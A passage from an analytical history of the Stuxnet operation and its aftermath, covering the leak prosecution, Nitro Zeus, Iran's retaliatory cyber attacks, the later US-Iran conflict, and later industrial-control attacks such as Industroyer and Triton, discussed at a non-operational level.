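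The 2012 accounts also differ on how much the operation included. On 19 June Nakashima, Warrick and two colleagues reported that the United States and Israel had jointly developed Flame, the espionage tool that shared code with the earlier version of Stuxnet. Officials had told Sanger that Flame was not part of Olympic Games, but would not say whether the United States had built it. The two accounts are compatible if the officials used the code name in a narrow sense.

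### An investigation that could not mention its subject

Senators from both parties attacked the disclosures within days. John McCain, a Republican, suspected the White House of leaking secrets to help the president win re-election. Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said other countries might stop working with the United States if it could not keep a secret. The president's spokesman called the suggestion of authorised leaks for political gain "grossly irresponsible". Obama told reporters, "These are criminal acts when they release information like this."

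None of them confirmed the story, but their complaints about leaked classified details made sense only if much of it was true. Israeli officials were more careful. Isaac Ben-Israel, an adviser to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, declined to tell the Associated Press (2012) whether Israel had been involved.

The Justice Department appointed two prosecutors to trace the leaks. The FBI questioned Cartwright, by then retired, on 2 November 2012. Prosecutors then faced the risk that a trial would force the government to confirm the operation, and the case stalled. The New York Review of Books wrote in September 2016 that the government had dropped the case for this reason.

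A few weeks later, on 17 October, Cartwright pleaded guilty to making false statements. He had told the FBI that he had not given one reporter classified information or confirmed it for him, and that he had never discussed a particular country with another. Anchorage Daily News' *Retired US general charged with lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016) names the reporters as Sanger and Daniel Klaidman, then of Newsweek. The charge allowed prosecutors to punish him for lying about the conversations without proving in open court that the operation had taken place. The Justice Department's announcement mentions neither Iran nor Stuxnet.

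"I knew I was not the source of the story," Cartwright said in a statement quoted by TheBlaze's *Retired four-star general admits he leaked classified info to New York Times* (2016). His disclosures began in January 2012, about a year into Sanger's reporting, which gives his denial some support. He may have confirmed details that others had supplied. He faced up to five years in prison, but Obama pardoned him in January 2017, before he was sentenced.

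Cartwright's conviction and the dates of his career are public record, but accounts of the meetings, the centrifuge rubble and the president's reasoning still rest on what unnamed people told reporters. By early 2016, as *US planned major cyberattack on Iran, Berlin fest doc claims* (2016) noted, neither the US nor the Israeli government had acknowledged Stuxnet. That spring the US defence secretary, Ash Carter, said openly that the military was using cyber weapons against the Islamic State, though the US government still did not acknowledge using Stuxnet.

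### Hayden's way of talking about it

Michael Hayden, a retired general who had led the NSA and then, until 2009, the CIA, was running the CIA when version 0.5 was in circulation. In the *60 Minutes* broadcast of March 2012, he called the attack "a good idea" but would not speculate about who had carried it out. He said the rest of the world would conclude that "someone has legitimated this kind of activity". In an unaired part of the interview, published in CBS News' *Gen. Hayden*, he placed the attack among the covert actions that lie between peace and war. Asked hypothetically who would have to authorise such a thing in the United States, he said it "gets approved in the West Wing".

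Hayden's best-known remark compares Stuxnet to the first use of the atomic bomb. *Key To Cybersecurity Lies Between Policy and Tech, Says Former CIA Director* (Wereschagin, 2016) reports a version from a speech at Carnegie Mellon University, where he said the attack had "the whiff of August 1945." He said the damage to Iran's programme was good news taken by itself, but that somebody, probably a state, had in peacetime destroyed what another country would call critical infrastructure.

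The comparison between Stuxnet and the atomic bomb concerns the arrival of a new class of weapon. The two differed in damage and secrecy. The atomic bombs killed many tens of thousands of people, whereas Stuxnet broke machines. President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day, so other governments and the American public could start arguing about the new weapon immediately. Sanger made a different nuclear comparison on NPR. He said that Americans have debated for decades when to use nuclear weapons, even though their design is still secret, and that they could do the same with cyber weapons.

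Hayden agreed that secrecy was preventing this. He told Gibney that the subject was "hideously over-classified", and that for a long time he had been afraid to say "computer network attack" aloud. He thought the secrecy came from the spy agencies where the weapons had originated. In his own interviews, he could discuss the consequences of the attack only by leaving out who had carried it out.

### Nitro Zeus

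*Zero Days* also disclosed a much larger plan, Nitro Zeus, which one of the film's sources called "a full-scale cyber war, with no attribution". The plan targeted Iran's air defences, military communications, power grid, transport and financial systems, among others. BuzzFeed News reports that American hackers had already broken into the relevant networks and placed hundreds of thousands of implants, hidden software that could start an attack on command. They went back almost every night to check that the implants still worked and would not go off by accident.

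The plan gave Obama an alternative to conventional war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies, according to IBTimes UK's *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid*. White House officials considered it urgent because Israel might strike Iran and draw in the United States. BuzzFeed News reports that the plan involved hundreds of staff and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while IBTimes UK reports thousands of staff and a cost of tens of millions. The administration shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, according to The Washington Times (2016).

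These claims need more caution than most because viewers cannot tell which source said what. The film's main witness is an actor who speaks lines drawn from interviews with several NSA and CIA employees. BuzzFeed News, which saw the research notes, counted at least five sources with direct knowledge of the programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment.

If the reports are accurate, planning for Nitro Zeus went far beyond the limits of Olympic Games. Obama had asked whether the worm might accidentally cut off a hospital's electricity, but the new plan deliberately included the power grid. Some people in the State Department and the NSA worried about whether such operations were legal or ethical, and colleagues in other agencies regarded the State Department as a "wet blanket" for raising these concerns. One source told Gibney that some planners had no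 idea what their attacks might do, and that taking down part of a grid could black out the whole country.

It is harder to show that Stuxnet made US planners willing to consider Nitro Zeus. Air forces had bombed power stations long before anyone could hack them, and Nitro Zeus was a plan for a war that did not happen, whereas Olympic Games was a peacetime attack. A separate plan is closer to the precedent set by Stuxnet. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nitro Zeus* describes a proposal by US intelligence agencies to plant a destructive worm in Fordow, Iran's other enrichment plant, as a follow-up to Olympic Games. The operation would have needed only the president's authorisation.

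Written evidence also suggests that the government was making such attacks a regular option. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret directive from the year before, in which Obama told the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies to draw up a list of foreign systems that the United States should maintain the means to attack. Other documents he leaked record 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but they do not show that any of these did physical damage.

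## 2011 to 2026: Iran's response and the exchange of attacks that followed

Obama had worried that other countries would follow the American example, and Iran had the best reason to do so. In the three years after researchers exposed Stuxnet, Iran enlarged its cyber forces and flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. According to US intelligence, it also wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. It is hard to say how much of this Stuxnet caused, because Iran also faced street protests, tighter sanctions and further cyber attacks in those years.

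### Iran's cyber forces before and after Stuxnet

Iran had military hackers before it knew about Stuxnet. The Conversation cites an estimate that the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of the armed forces that protects the regime, employed about 2,400 people in cyber warfare in 2008. In 2009 huge crowds protested against President Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election and used Twitter, Facebook and YouTube to organise. That December a group called the Iranian Cyber Army defaced Twitter's homepage. USIP's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War* dates the start of Iranian cyber attacks on the United States to that incident. *Iran’s Activity in Cyberspace* (2020) argues that the unrest had by then made a cyber strategy "a vital necessity" for the regime.

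Iran made its large investments in cyber capabilities after Stuxnet. According to United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), an American group that campaigns against the Iranian government, Iran allotted $1 billion in July 2011 for cyber defence, attack and the training of specialists. In 2012 it set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to make policy. According to The Cipher Brief, the armed forces acquired a Cyber Defense Command within a few years of Stuxnet.

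Most analysts attribute Iran's rapid cyber build-up to both the protests and Stuxnet. Freilich (2024), in *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, names them as the two main reasons, and UANI says the protests laid the groundwork and Stuxnet was the catalyst. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2018), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, gives Stuxnet more weight and dates the acceleration to 2009 and 2010. Stuxnet could not have caused an acceleration in 2009, because nobody outside the operation recognised the worm until June 2010.

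Iran would probably have built a cyber force even without Stuxnet. Its rulers had just watched their opponents organise protests online, and other states were investing too. The United States set up its own Cyber Command in 2010 (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). But the protests mainly gave Iran a reason to watch and censor its own citizens. Stuxnet better explains why it also wanted to protect industrial sites and be able to hurt foreign companies. No Iranian record of these decisions is public, so we can only guess how much of the $1 billion was due to each cause.

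### Flooded banks and a wiped oil company

The attacks on American banks were technically simple. The hackers sent so much traffic to a bank's website that customers could not get through, a method called denial of service. The Department of Justice counted more than 176 days of attacks between late 2011 and mid-2013, and put the banks' costs at tens of millions of dollars. The attacks hit at least 46 financial companies, according to the indictment reported by Fortune (2016). The hackers called the campaign Operation Ababil and posed as a group linked to Hamas, a cover that The Cipher Brief calls a "thin veil".

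In March 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks. The seven worked for private companies with links to the Revolutionary Guards. Iran's foreign ministry, quoted in USIP's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*, objected that the United States had offered no documentary evidence. Prosecutors also accused one of the seven of breaking into the control system of the small Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. This intrusion more closely resembled Stuxnet, but the intruder could not have opened the dam's gate because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

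The attack on Saudi Aramco did much more damage. On 15 August 2012 a program that researchers named Shamoon began erasing data on the company's office computers. The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012) took its figure from Aramco, which said it had restored its main internal network ten days later. Oil production continued because it ran on isolated systems, like those Stuxnet had reached at Natanz.

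A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility for the attack. American officials blamed Iran but gave no specific evidence, according to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a database kept by a NATO-accredited research centre. The entry also states that a company insider released the program. But in December 2012 the Saudi interior ministry's spokesman said that the attackers had worked from several foreign countries and that no Aramco employee or contractor had taken part, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). He declined to reveal the investigation's results, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

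### The NSA memorandum of April 2013

A leaked NSA document provided better evidence of Iran's part and its motives. NSA staff wrote it on 12 April 2013 as talking points for their director, General Keith Alexander, before a meeting with GCHQ. Snowden passed it to journalists, and The Intercept published it in February 2015 with the article *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks*.

Based on intercepted communications, the NSA memorandum *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* states that the bank attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. It also attributes the Aramco attack to Iran without qualification and calls it the first destructive cyber attack the NSA had seen from that country.

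The NSA staff then linked Shamoon to an earlier attack on Iran. In April 2012 somebody had used a wiper, a program that erases a computer's data, against Iran's oil industry. Four months later Shamoon erased data at Saudi Aramco, the oil company of Iran's main regional rival. The NSA staff called the two attacks similar and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". Kaspersky examined disks from the Iranian machines in 2012 and judged that Shamoon was a different program, probably the work of imitators. If both assessments are right, Iran copied the idea of the attack but wrote its own, cruder code.

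The Intercept's headline goes further than the NSA memorandum. The NSA staff wrote "others", not "the West", and they did not mention Stuxnet or say who had attacked Iran's oil industry. The memorandum is good evidence that Iran learned from being attacked, but it refers to the wiper attack, and the belief that the United States or Israel was responsible for that attack comes from other reporting.

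The document strengthens the case that Flame was a Western tool. It lists "Iran's discovery of FLAME" among the events that the NSA and GCHQ had handled together to maintain their coverage of Iran. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) describes the two agencies as working to contain the damage after Iran found surveillance tools on its networks, and they would have had less to contain if the tools had belonged to someone else.

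An internal document is more trustworthy about Iran's motives than a public accusation would be, because it was not written to persuade Iran or American voters. But the phrase "activities against Iran's nuclear sector" is broad. It covers Stuxnet, and it might also cover the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists or the sanctions. FDD describes the bank attacks as retaliation for sanctions, and banks would be a natural target because they enforce financial sanctions.

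The timing of the bank attacks does not show why Iran launched them. The NSA dated the series from August 2012, although prosecutors traced the first attacks to late 2011. By that August, Iran had been hit by the wiper, found Flame and lost its European oil customers to an embargo, and The New York Times had reported that Obama personally approved the attacks on Natanz. Iran's leaders could have been responding to any or all of these events.

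Later events suggest that politics determined when Iran used its new cyber forces. Anderson and Sadjadpour's report for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) found that the cycle of disruptive attacks subsided after the 2015 nuclear deal reduced the conflict with Washington. Iran still had its hackers. But the president did not control them, and some attacks had little to do with the nuclear dispute. In April 2013 the NSA had seen no sign that Iran was planning a destructive attack on an American target, but in February 2014 Iranian hackers wiped data at the Las Vegas Sands casino company, whose chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested dropping a nuclear bomb on Iran.

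Stuxnet probably sped up Iran's build-up and gave its leaders a grievance to cite, but they already had hackers and other grievances. The build-up was still a drawback for the operation's planners, because a country that could not retaliate in kind in 2010 could, within two years, at least disrupt their banks and their allies' companies.

### Water, a port and three steel plants

Iran's exchange with Israel came closer to Stuxnet's methods because both sides attacked equipment that runs everyday services. In April 2020, hackers broke into controllers at several Israeli water and sewage sites. Israeli officials said they had stopped the attack before it did serious harm, but that it could have disrupted the chemical treatment of drinking water. Iran denied involvement.

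On 9 May computers failed at Shahid Rajaee, Iran's main container port, and ships and lorries backed up for days. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Israel had caused the failure in retaliation for the attack on its water systems. The head of Iran's port authority said the hackers had damaged only some private operators' systems. If the report was right, Israel retaliated within about two weeks and, unlike Stuxnet's makers, chose an attack that Iran was bound to notice.

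The hackers who attacked Iran's steel industry in June 2022 wanted publicity. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked Khuzestan Steel, Hormozgan Steel and Mobarakeh Steel. Mobarakeh had unwittingly helped Stuxnet to spread in 2010. The group published video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire at the Khuzestan plant after the workers had moved away. It said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. Khuzestan Steel's management said the attack had failed to damage the plant.

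The main public evidence of physical damage is the attackers' own video. Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a group of hackers opposed to the regime. Many analysts suspect that Israel is behind it, partly because few private groups could manipulate a steel plant and time the spill to spare the workers. Israel has not acknowledged any link. A state that uses such a group can deny its role and still send the victim a message. The Olympic Games operation had no such arrangement.

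### From sabotage to open war

Covert sabotage at best postponed the choice between a deal with Iran and a war. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment for several years, which Stuxnet had not done, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 and Iran expanded the programme again.

Further sabotage did not stop the expansion and at least once gave Iran an occasion to speed it up. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the 3.6 per cent it had announced in 2006 and most of the way to weapons grade. By May 2026 US officials put the stockpile at 400 to 450 kilograms, according to Shafaq News' *Iran, US postpone enriched uranium talks to later negotiation stage* (2026). The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of such material, if enriched further, is enough for one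 bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. Cyber Command took part, but this time bombs did the damage. Several unnamed US officials said its operators had disrupted a separate military system connected to the three sites, which helped to stop Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) reports that the operators attacked an "aim point", a single device on the network such as a router or server, because breaking into a system at one of the fortified sites would have been harder. The officials would not say what the device was.

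A ceasefire that began on 24 June 2025 lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers". The Department of War's transcript of the briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, records him saying that they had blinded Iran's ability "to see, communicate and respond" before more than 100 aircraft took off.

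The March statement was a marked change from the silence over Stuxnet. Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, called it the most public acknowledgement so far of the command's role in major operations. After the June 2025 strikes, Caine had only included Cyber Command in a list of supporting commands (Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Between those two statements, Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas during the American raid on Venezuela, as Lawfare recounts. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting chief, told senators that the military was now "treating a cyber capability just like we would a kinetic capability", that is, like a bomb or missile.

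Officials were open about the command's involvement but not about what it had achieved, so Caine's description is hard to check. When Rudd reported to the Senate in June, he described his command's work against Iran only in general terms. Iran was still able to respond. Caine said in his briefing that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles, and Iranian strikes damaged US diplomatic buildings in four countries, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The disruption may have mattered most in the first hours. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether cyber operations mainly help to enable a first strike or can also support the fighting that follows.

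The war did not settle the nuclear question either. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in March that Midnight Hammer had "obliterated" the programme and that Iran had then refused a deal and stalled for time. But Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has suggested that Iran offered, before the February attack, to dilute its highly enriched uranium, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026) reports. The two countries agreed a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute the stockpile and waived sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). If Araghchi is right, Iran had already offered that dilution before the war.

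The memorandum did not hold, and after talks had stalled by the end of June, fighting resumed on 8 July. American officials had already warned that Iran's hackers would keep working regardless of any agreement. In *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), one official said that cyber operations were "definitely part of warfare that keeps going".

In November 2026 the two governments were still negotiating over the uranium. Iran's foreign ministry ruled out sending it abroad and said that the IAEA had no procedure for inspecting bombed sites. International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) quotes an Iranian lawmaker who claimed that the 2025 strikes destroyed only buildings above ground and left the centrifuges and the uranium enriched to 60 per cent undamaged. Nobody outside Iran can verify this without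 inspectors at the sites.

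## Reuse of the code and later attacks on industrial plants

Other countries besides Iran could learn from Stuxnet. By the autumn of 2010, copies of the worm were circulating in many countries, and security companies were publishing detailed accounts of how it worked. People who say that its techniques spread may mean that its makers reused their own code, that strangers copied its use of a Windows flaw, or that other attackers adopted the idea of sabotaging a plant through its controllers. There is good evidence for the first two, but it is much harder to show that later attacks on plants drew on Stuxnet.

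### Duqu, Flame and Gauss

In September 2011 CrySyS Lab, a security research group at a Budapest university, discovered a spying program that it named Duqu, after the "~DQ" at the start of its file names. Duqu logged keystrokes, collected information about the computer and its network, and deleted itself after 36 days. It had no code for industrial controllers, although some of the infected organisations made industrial control equipment. Iran may have found Duqu first. In April 2011 Iranian officials announced an attack by a virus they called Stars, but they released no sample. Several researchers now think Stars was Duqu, part of which was hidden in a Hubble photograph of colliding galaxies.

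Duqu and Stuxnet shared the software that installed and hid them. Their drivers were so alike that an automatic system at F-Secure, a Finnish security company, labelled Duqu's driver as Stuxnet. Symantec concluded that Duqu's makers had either written Stuxnet or had access to its source code, rather than just a captured copy, which anyone could study by then. Dell SecureWorks, another security company, thought the evidence of a common origin was circumstantial. Most analysts have agreed with Symantec, and Kaspersky later traced both programs to Tilded, the code base of Stuxnet versions 1.x.

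Flame's link to Stuxnet is better documented. When Kaspersky announced the discovery of Flame in May 2012, it thought the two were parallel projects with no shared code. Dark Reading's *'Conclusive' Link Found Between Stuxnet And Flame* reported that Kaspersky changed its mind two weeks later. Kaspersky's *Resource 207* (2012) explains that one module of the 2009 version of Stuxnet was a Flame plugin. Symantec had already listed this module, the largest in that version, and associated it with spreading by USB stick. By March 2010 the makers had removed it and moved at least part of its function elsewhere in the worm. Kaspersky concluded that separate teams had built the two programs but had cooperated at least once. The code passed from Flame to Stuxnet, so Flame is not a descendant of the worm.

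Gauss, which Kaspersky announced in August 2012, was built on the same platform as Flame. It stole passwords and banking details, mostly in Lebanon. It also carried an encrypted payload that would unlock only on a computer with a particular configuration. Kaspersky could not decrypt the payload and asked outside cryptographers for help. Gauss is indirectly connected to Stuxnet, mainly through Flame.

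These three programs are evidence of a large, well-organised developer or group of developers, not of proliferation. Sharing code saved the developers work, but it also helped analysts find other operations once one was exposed. Kaspersky found Gauss by looking for programs that resembled Flame.

### The Windows shortcut flaw

Symantec's timeline wrongly attributes the first known use of the shortcut flaw, in November 2008, to Zlob, a large family of criminal malware. If Zlob had used it first, Stuxnet's makers might have learned of the flaw from criminals.

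The supposed Zlob sample pointed to a file called "fanny.bmp" and attracted little interest in 2010. *A Fanny Equation*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company came across the sample again in 2014. Its researchers were studying the Equation Group, a highly skilled team of spies, and had written a rule to detect the group's code library. The rule matched a worm from 2008 that spread through the shortcut flaw, and the researchers named the worm Fanny. According to *Equation Group Questions and Answers*, Kaspersky's summary of the investigation, Fanny gathered information about targets in the Middle East and Asia and used two zero-days that later turned up in Stuxnet. CIO, a trade magazine, reported that Fanny seemed designed to map air-gapped networks and that significant details pointed to the NSA.

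So the flaw's known history begins with a state. If the Equation Group belongs to the NSA, the US government knew for at least 20 months about a flaw in almost every Windows computer in America and did not tell Microsoft.

Unrelated malware writers began using the flaw about a week after it became public. Virus Bulletin's *Chim Chymine* (2010), written by researchers at the laboratory that found one of the first imitators, reports that several simple worms included experimental uses of shortcut files by 20 July 2010. By 23 July the laboratory had identified Chymine, which used the flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes. F-Secure noted that the makers of Vobfus, an older worm, had added an exploit for the flaw to their latest version. Microsoft released its fix on 2 August. That month, according to eWeek's *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August*, three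 of the 20 most common malicious programs on Kaspersky's list relied on the flaw.

Attackers continued for years to exploit a vulnerability that Stuxnet had used. The figures below come from Kaspersky's *The 0-day Vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* (2014) and *Attacks with Exploits*, and from a Hewlett Packard Enterprise study summarised in DShield's *Highlights from the 2016 HPE Annual Cyber Threat Report*.

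| Period | How common the shortcut flaw was | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 to June 2014 | 19 million users encountered it | Kaspersky |
| 2014 and 2015 | The most exploited flaw in both years | DShield |
| 2015 | 27 per cent of users who met any exploit, or about 1.5 million | Kaspersky |
| 2016 | 25 per cent of users who met any exploit, or about 1.1 million | Kaspersky |

The figure of 19 million overstates the number of attacks, as Kaspersky itself warned. A worm on a neglected server keeps creating malicious shortcuts in a shared folder, and each time a protected user clicks one, it counts as a detection. Almost two-thirds of the detections were on Windows XP, and Vietnam accounted for 42 per cent. The later percentages probably also include many detections from old infections, so they are good evidence that the flaw persisted but weak evidence that anyone was still choosing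 to attack with it.

Some professionals did choose to exploit the flaw. Kaspersky lists Naikon, a Chinese-speaking group that spied on governments and businesses in Asia, and Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments. Microsoft's fix was also incomplete. Virus Bulletin's *The ghost of Stuxnet past* (2015) reported that Microsoft had to patch the flaw again in March 2015, so for more than four years even people who installed every update were not fully protected.

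Stuxnet caused only some of this harm. Criminals exploit many flaws after somebody discloses them, and computers that nobody updated would have stayed vulnerable however the shortcut flaw came to light. But because Stuxnet's makers kept the flaw secret and used it in a worm that spread widely, criminals learned of it before Microsoft had a fix. The people harmed as a result were mostly in countries with no part in the dispute over Natanz. None of them lost centrifuges or similar equipment, because the flaw only gets malware onto a Windows computer.

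### The power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had broken into the companies months earlier with infected email attachments and had stolen staff passwords. That day they took over control-room computers and opened circuit breakers remotely, while staff at one company watched the cursor move across the screen. They also erased computers and disabled the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

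A year later, on 17 December 2016, hackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. This time the commands came from software, which the security company ESET named Industroyer. It could send instructions in four of the standard communication protocols that grid equipment uses. It also had a component meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line before a fault can damage it. The industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted engineers to restore power with the relays disabled, so that the equipment might be damaged. The component failed because of a programming mistake.

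In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included both power cuts. Researchers call their unit Sandworm. Russia denies involvement.

Nobody has found Stuxnet code in either attack. The 2015 hackers did not need any, because they used the distributors' own control software much as an operator would. Industroyer was closer to Stuxnet in that it acted on equipment automatically, but its makers wrote it for different devices and did not try to hide its effects, since a power cut is meant to be noticed. If Dragos is right about the relays, the attackers intended to cause physical damage, as Stuxnet's makers did, but they did not succeed.

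### Triton

The attack that most resembled Stuxnet targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. This system is a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Hackers loaded a program, since named Triton, onto the controllers, which were made by the French company Schneider Electric. The program would have let the hackers change what the controllers did without disrupting their apparently normal operation. With the safety system disabled, a fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

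The hackers' program accidentally caused the safety controllers to detect an error and shut down part of the plant, first in June 2017 and again in August. Engineers attributed the first shutdown to a mechanical fault, but investigators found the malware after the second. The security company FireEye linked the operation to a government research institute in Moscow, and the United States imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020. An American indictment made public in March 2022 charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of the institute.

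Triton's makers wrote their own code for a different manufacturer's controllers, but their method resembled Stuxnet's valve attack. Both attacks took over a protection system, for centrifuges at Natanz and for people in Saudi Arabia, and concealed the change. Triton's makers could have learned this method from the published analyses of Stuxnet. They could also have worked it out themselves, since anyone who wants to wreck a plant has to deal with the systems that would prevent the damage.

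### Other attacks, 2014 to 2025

| Date | Target | Held responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported December 2014 | A German steel mill | Nobody publicly named | Staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and it suffered heavy damage |
| April 2022 | Ukrainian substations | Sandworm | Defenders stopped a new version of Industroyer |
| April 2022 | Unknown | A state, probably Russia | Researchers found Pipedream, a toolkit for attacking several makes of controller, before anyone was known to have used it |
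| October 2022 | A Ukrainian substation | Sandworm | Hackers cut the power on a day of mass missile strikes |
| January 2024 | Heating in Lviv, Ukraine | No government formally charged | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in freezing weather |
| December 2025 | More than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a heating plant | Russian state hackers | The attackers damaged control devices, but the sites kept generating |

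Investigators disagree about who was behind the Polish attack. In January 2026 Poland's computer emergency team linked it to a group usually associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET and Dragos linked it to Sandworm.

No published analysis ties these attacks to Stuxnet's code, though a Ukrainian-linked group did borrow the name. In 2024 the group said it had used a program called Fuxnet to disable 87,000 sensors in Moscow's underground utility network. The security company Claroty examined the material the group released and thought the attack had more likely damaged around 500 of the devices that collect the sensors' data.

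Of the later attacks, only the one on a furnace at a German steel mill is a fairly clear case of heavy physical damage, and the authorities never published the malware or named the mill. The 2022 attack on the Khuzestan steel plant may be another, if Predatory Sparrow's video of spilled steel is genuine. The other attacks mostly interrupted a service or disabled the electronics that control it.

### Did Langner's prediction come true?

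Langner wrote in 2013 that attacks inspired by Stuxnet would "almost definitely occur". He thought people were wrong to be reassured that the payload was specific to Natanz, because the methods could be used elsewhere. Any attacker could learn from the worm how to target the physical weak point of a process, falsify what operators see and get in through contractors. He called this a "wealth of knowledge, put on the street by the attackers".

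He accepted that Stuxnet had needed a state's resources. But he estimated that well over half of its development cost had gone into hiding the attack, and an imitator who wanted to be noticed could save that money. Imitators could also choose easier targets than enrichment plants, which nobody sells ready-made. Power stations and chemical plants all over the world use similar equipment from a handful of suppliers. Attackers could hire a badly paid control engineer who knew that equipment, accept a cruder and less reliable attack, and launch it at many sites at once. Specialists could eventually package the methods into tools for people who did not understand them.

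In 2011, by contrast, Symantec thought few attackers could produce a threat like Stuxnet and did not expect many such threats to appear, though it left open whether Stuxnet was a once-in-a-decade event.

Langner was right about what attackers would want. They targeted power grids, hit several sites at once and rarely tried to hide the effects. Pipedream is also close to the reusable toolkit he described. But he has so far been wrong about who would carry out the attacks. In almost every serious case where investigators have named a culprit, they named a state or a group they linked to one. Symantec's forecast of the number of attacks has been more accurate than his.

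Less capable groups have carried out smaller attacks. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and let water run for four hours, injuring nobody. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. The attackers got in because of a weak password, and using it required no knowledge of Stuxnet.

An older case is harder to reconcile with either forecast. In 2000 Vitek Boden, an Australian engineer who had helped to install a council's sewage control system, used a laptop and a radio to release hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage into parks and rivers. He acted alone, ten years before Stuxnet became publicly known. Langner is therefore right that sabotage of this kind does not strictly require a state. But Boden had an intimate knowledge of the system he attacked, which a copy of Stuxnet does not provide.

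The idea of damaging machinery through its controls was not new in 2010 either. In 2007 American researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers, and CNN broadcast the video that September. Stuxnet was much stronger proof, because it was used against a real adversary, and it may well have persuaded governments to spend money on such weapons. For Iran, the NSA's memorandum on what the country had learned from attacks on it provides some evidence of Stuxnet's influence. Nothing comparable is public about Russia, which has been behind most of the serious later attacks, so the claim that Stuxnet inspired them is a plausible guess.

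### Why destructive attacks have stayed rare

The main obstacle to reusing the code is that plants differ. Malware that steals files works on millions of office computers because they are much alike. But Symantec points out that each industrial controller is configured in its own way, so an attacker first needs the plant's design documents and then a copy of its equipment to test on. Even two power stations with the same controllers may have different pumps, wiring and safety limits. The attacker also has to know which changes will break something and which will only trip an alarm.

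Triton's makers had a state's money and apparently plenty of time, and they understood the safety controllers well enough to reprogram them, but they still shut the plant down twice by accident. Industroyer's makers knew the Ukrainian grid but got the relay component wrong. Stuxnet's makers avoided such failures, probably because they had a replica with real centrifuges, inside information, and chances to revise the code.

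Standard equipment reduces this problem, as Langner expected, but mainly for attacks that switch equipment off. Breakers are meant to open on command, so the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid could cause a power cut without knowing much about the grid's physics. To destroy a transformer or a turbine, they would have had to defeat protections that engineers designed for that specific machine.

Motives may also partly explain why attacks on industrial plants are rare. Criminals can make more money by locking a company's office computers and demanding a ransom than by breaking its machinery. A state at war may find missiles more dependable, as Russia seems to have done with Ukraine's power stations after 2022, and a state at peace has to consider retaliation. It is hard to say how much these reasons explain, because they would hold back an attacker whether or not it was capable of such an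 attack.

There may also be more sabotage than anyone knows, because a successful copy of the valve attack would look like a run of bad maintenance. Nobody recognised Stuxnet's first version for five years or fast16 for two decades, and the engineers at the Saudi plant misdiagnosed the first shutdown. Most known cases are attacks that were meant to be seen or that went wrong.

### The reconstructed source code

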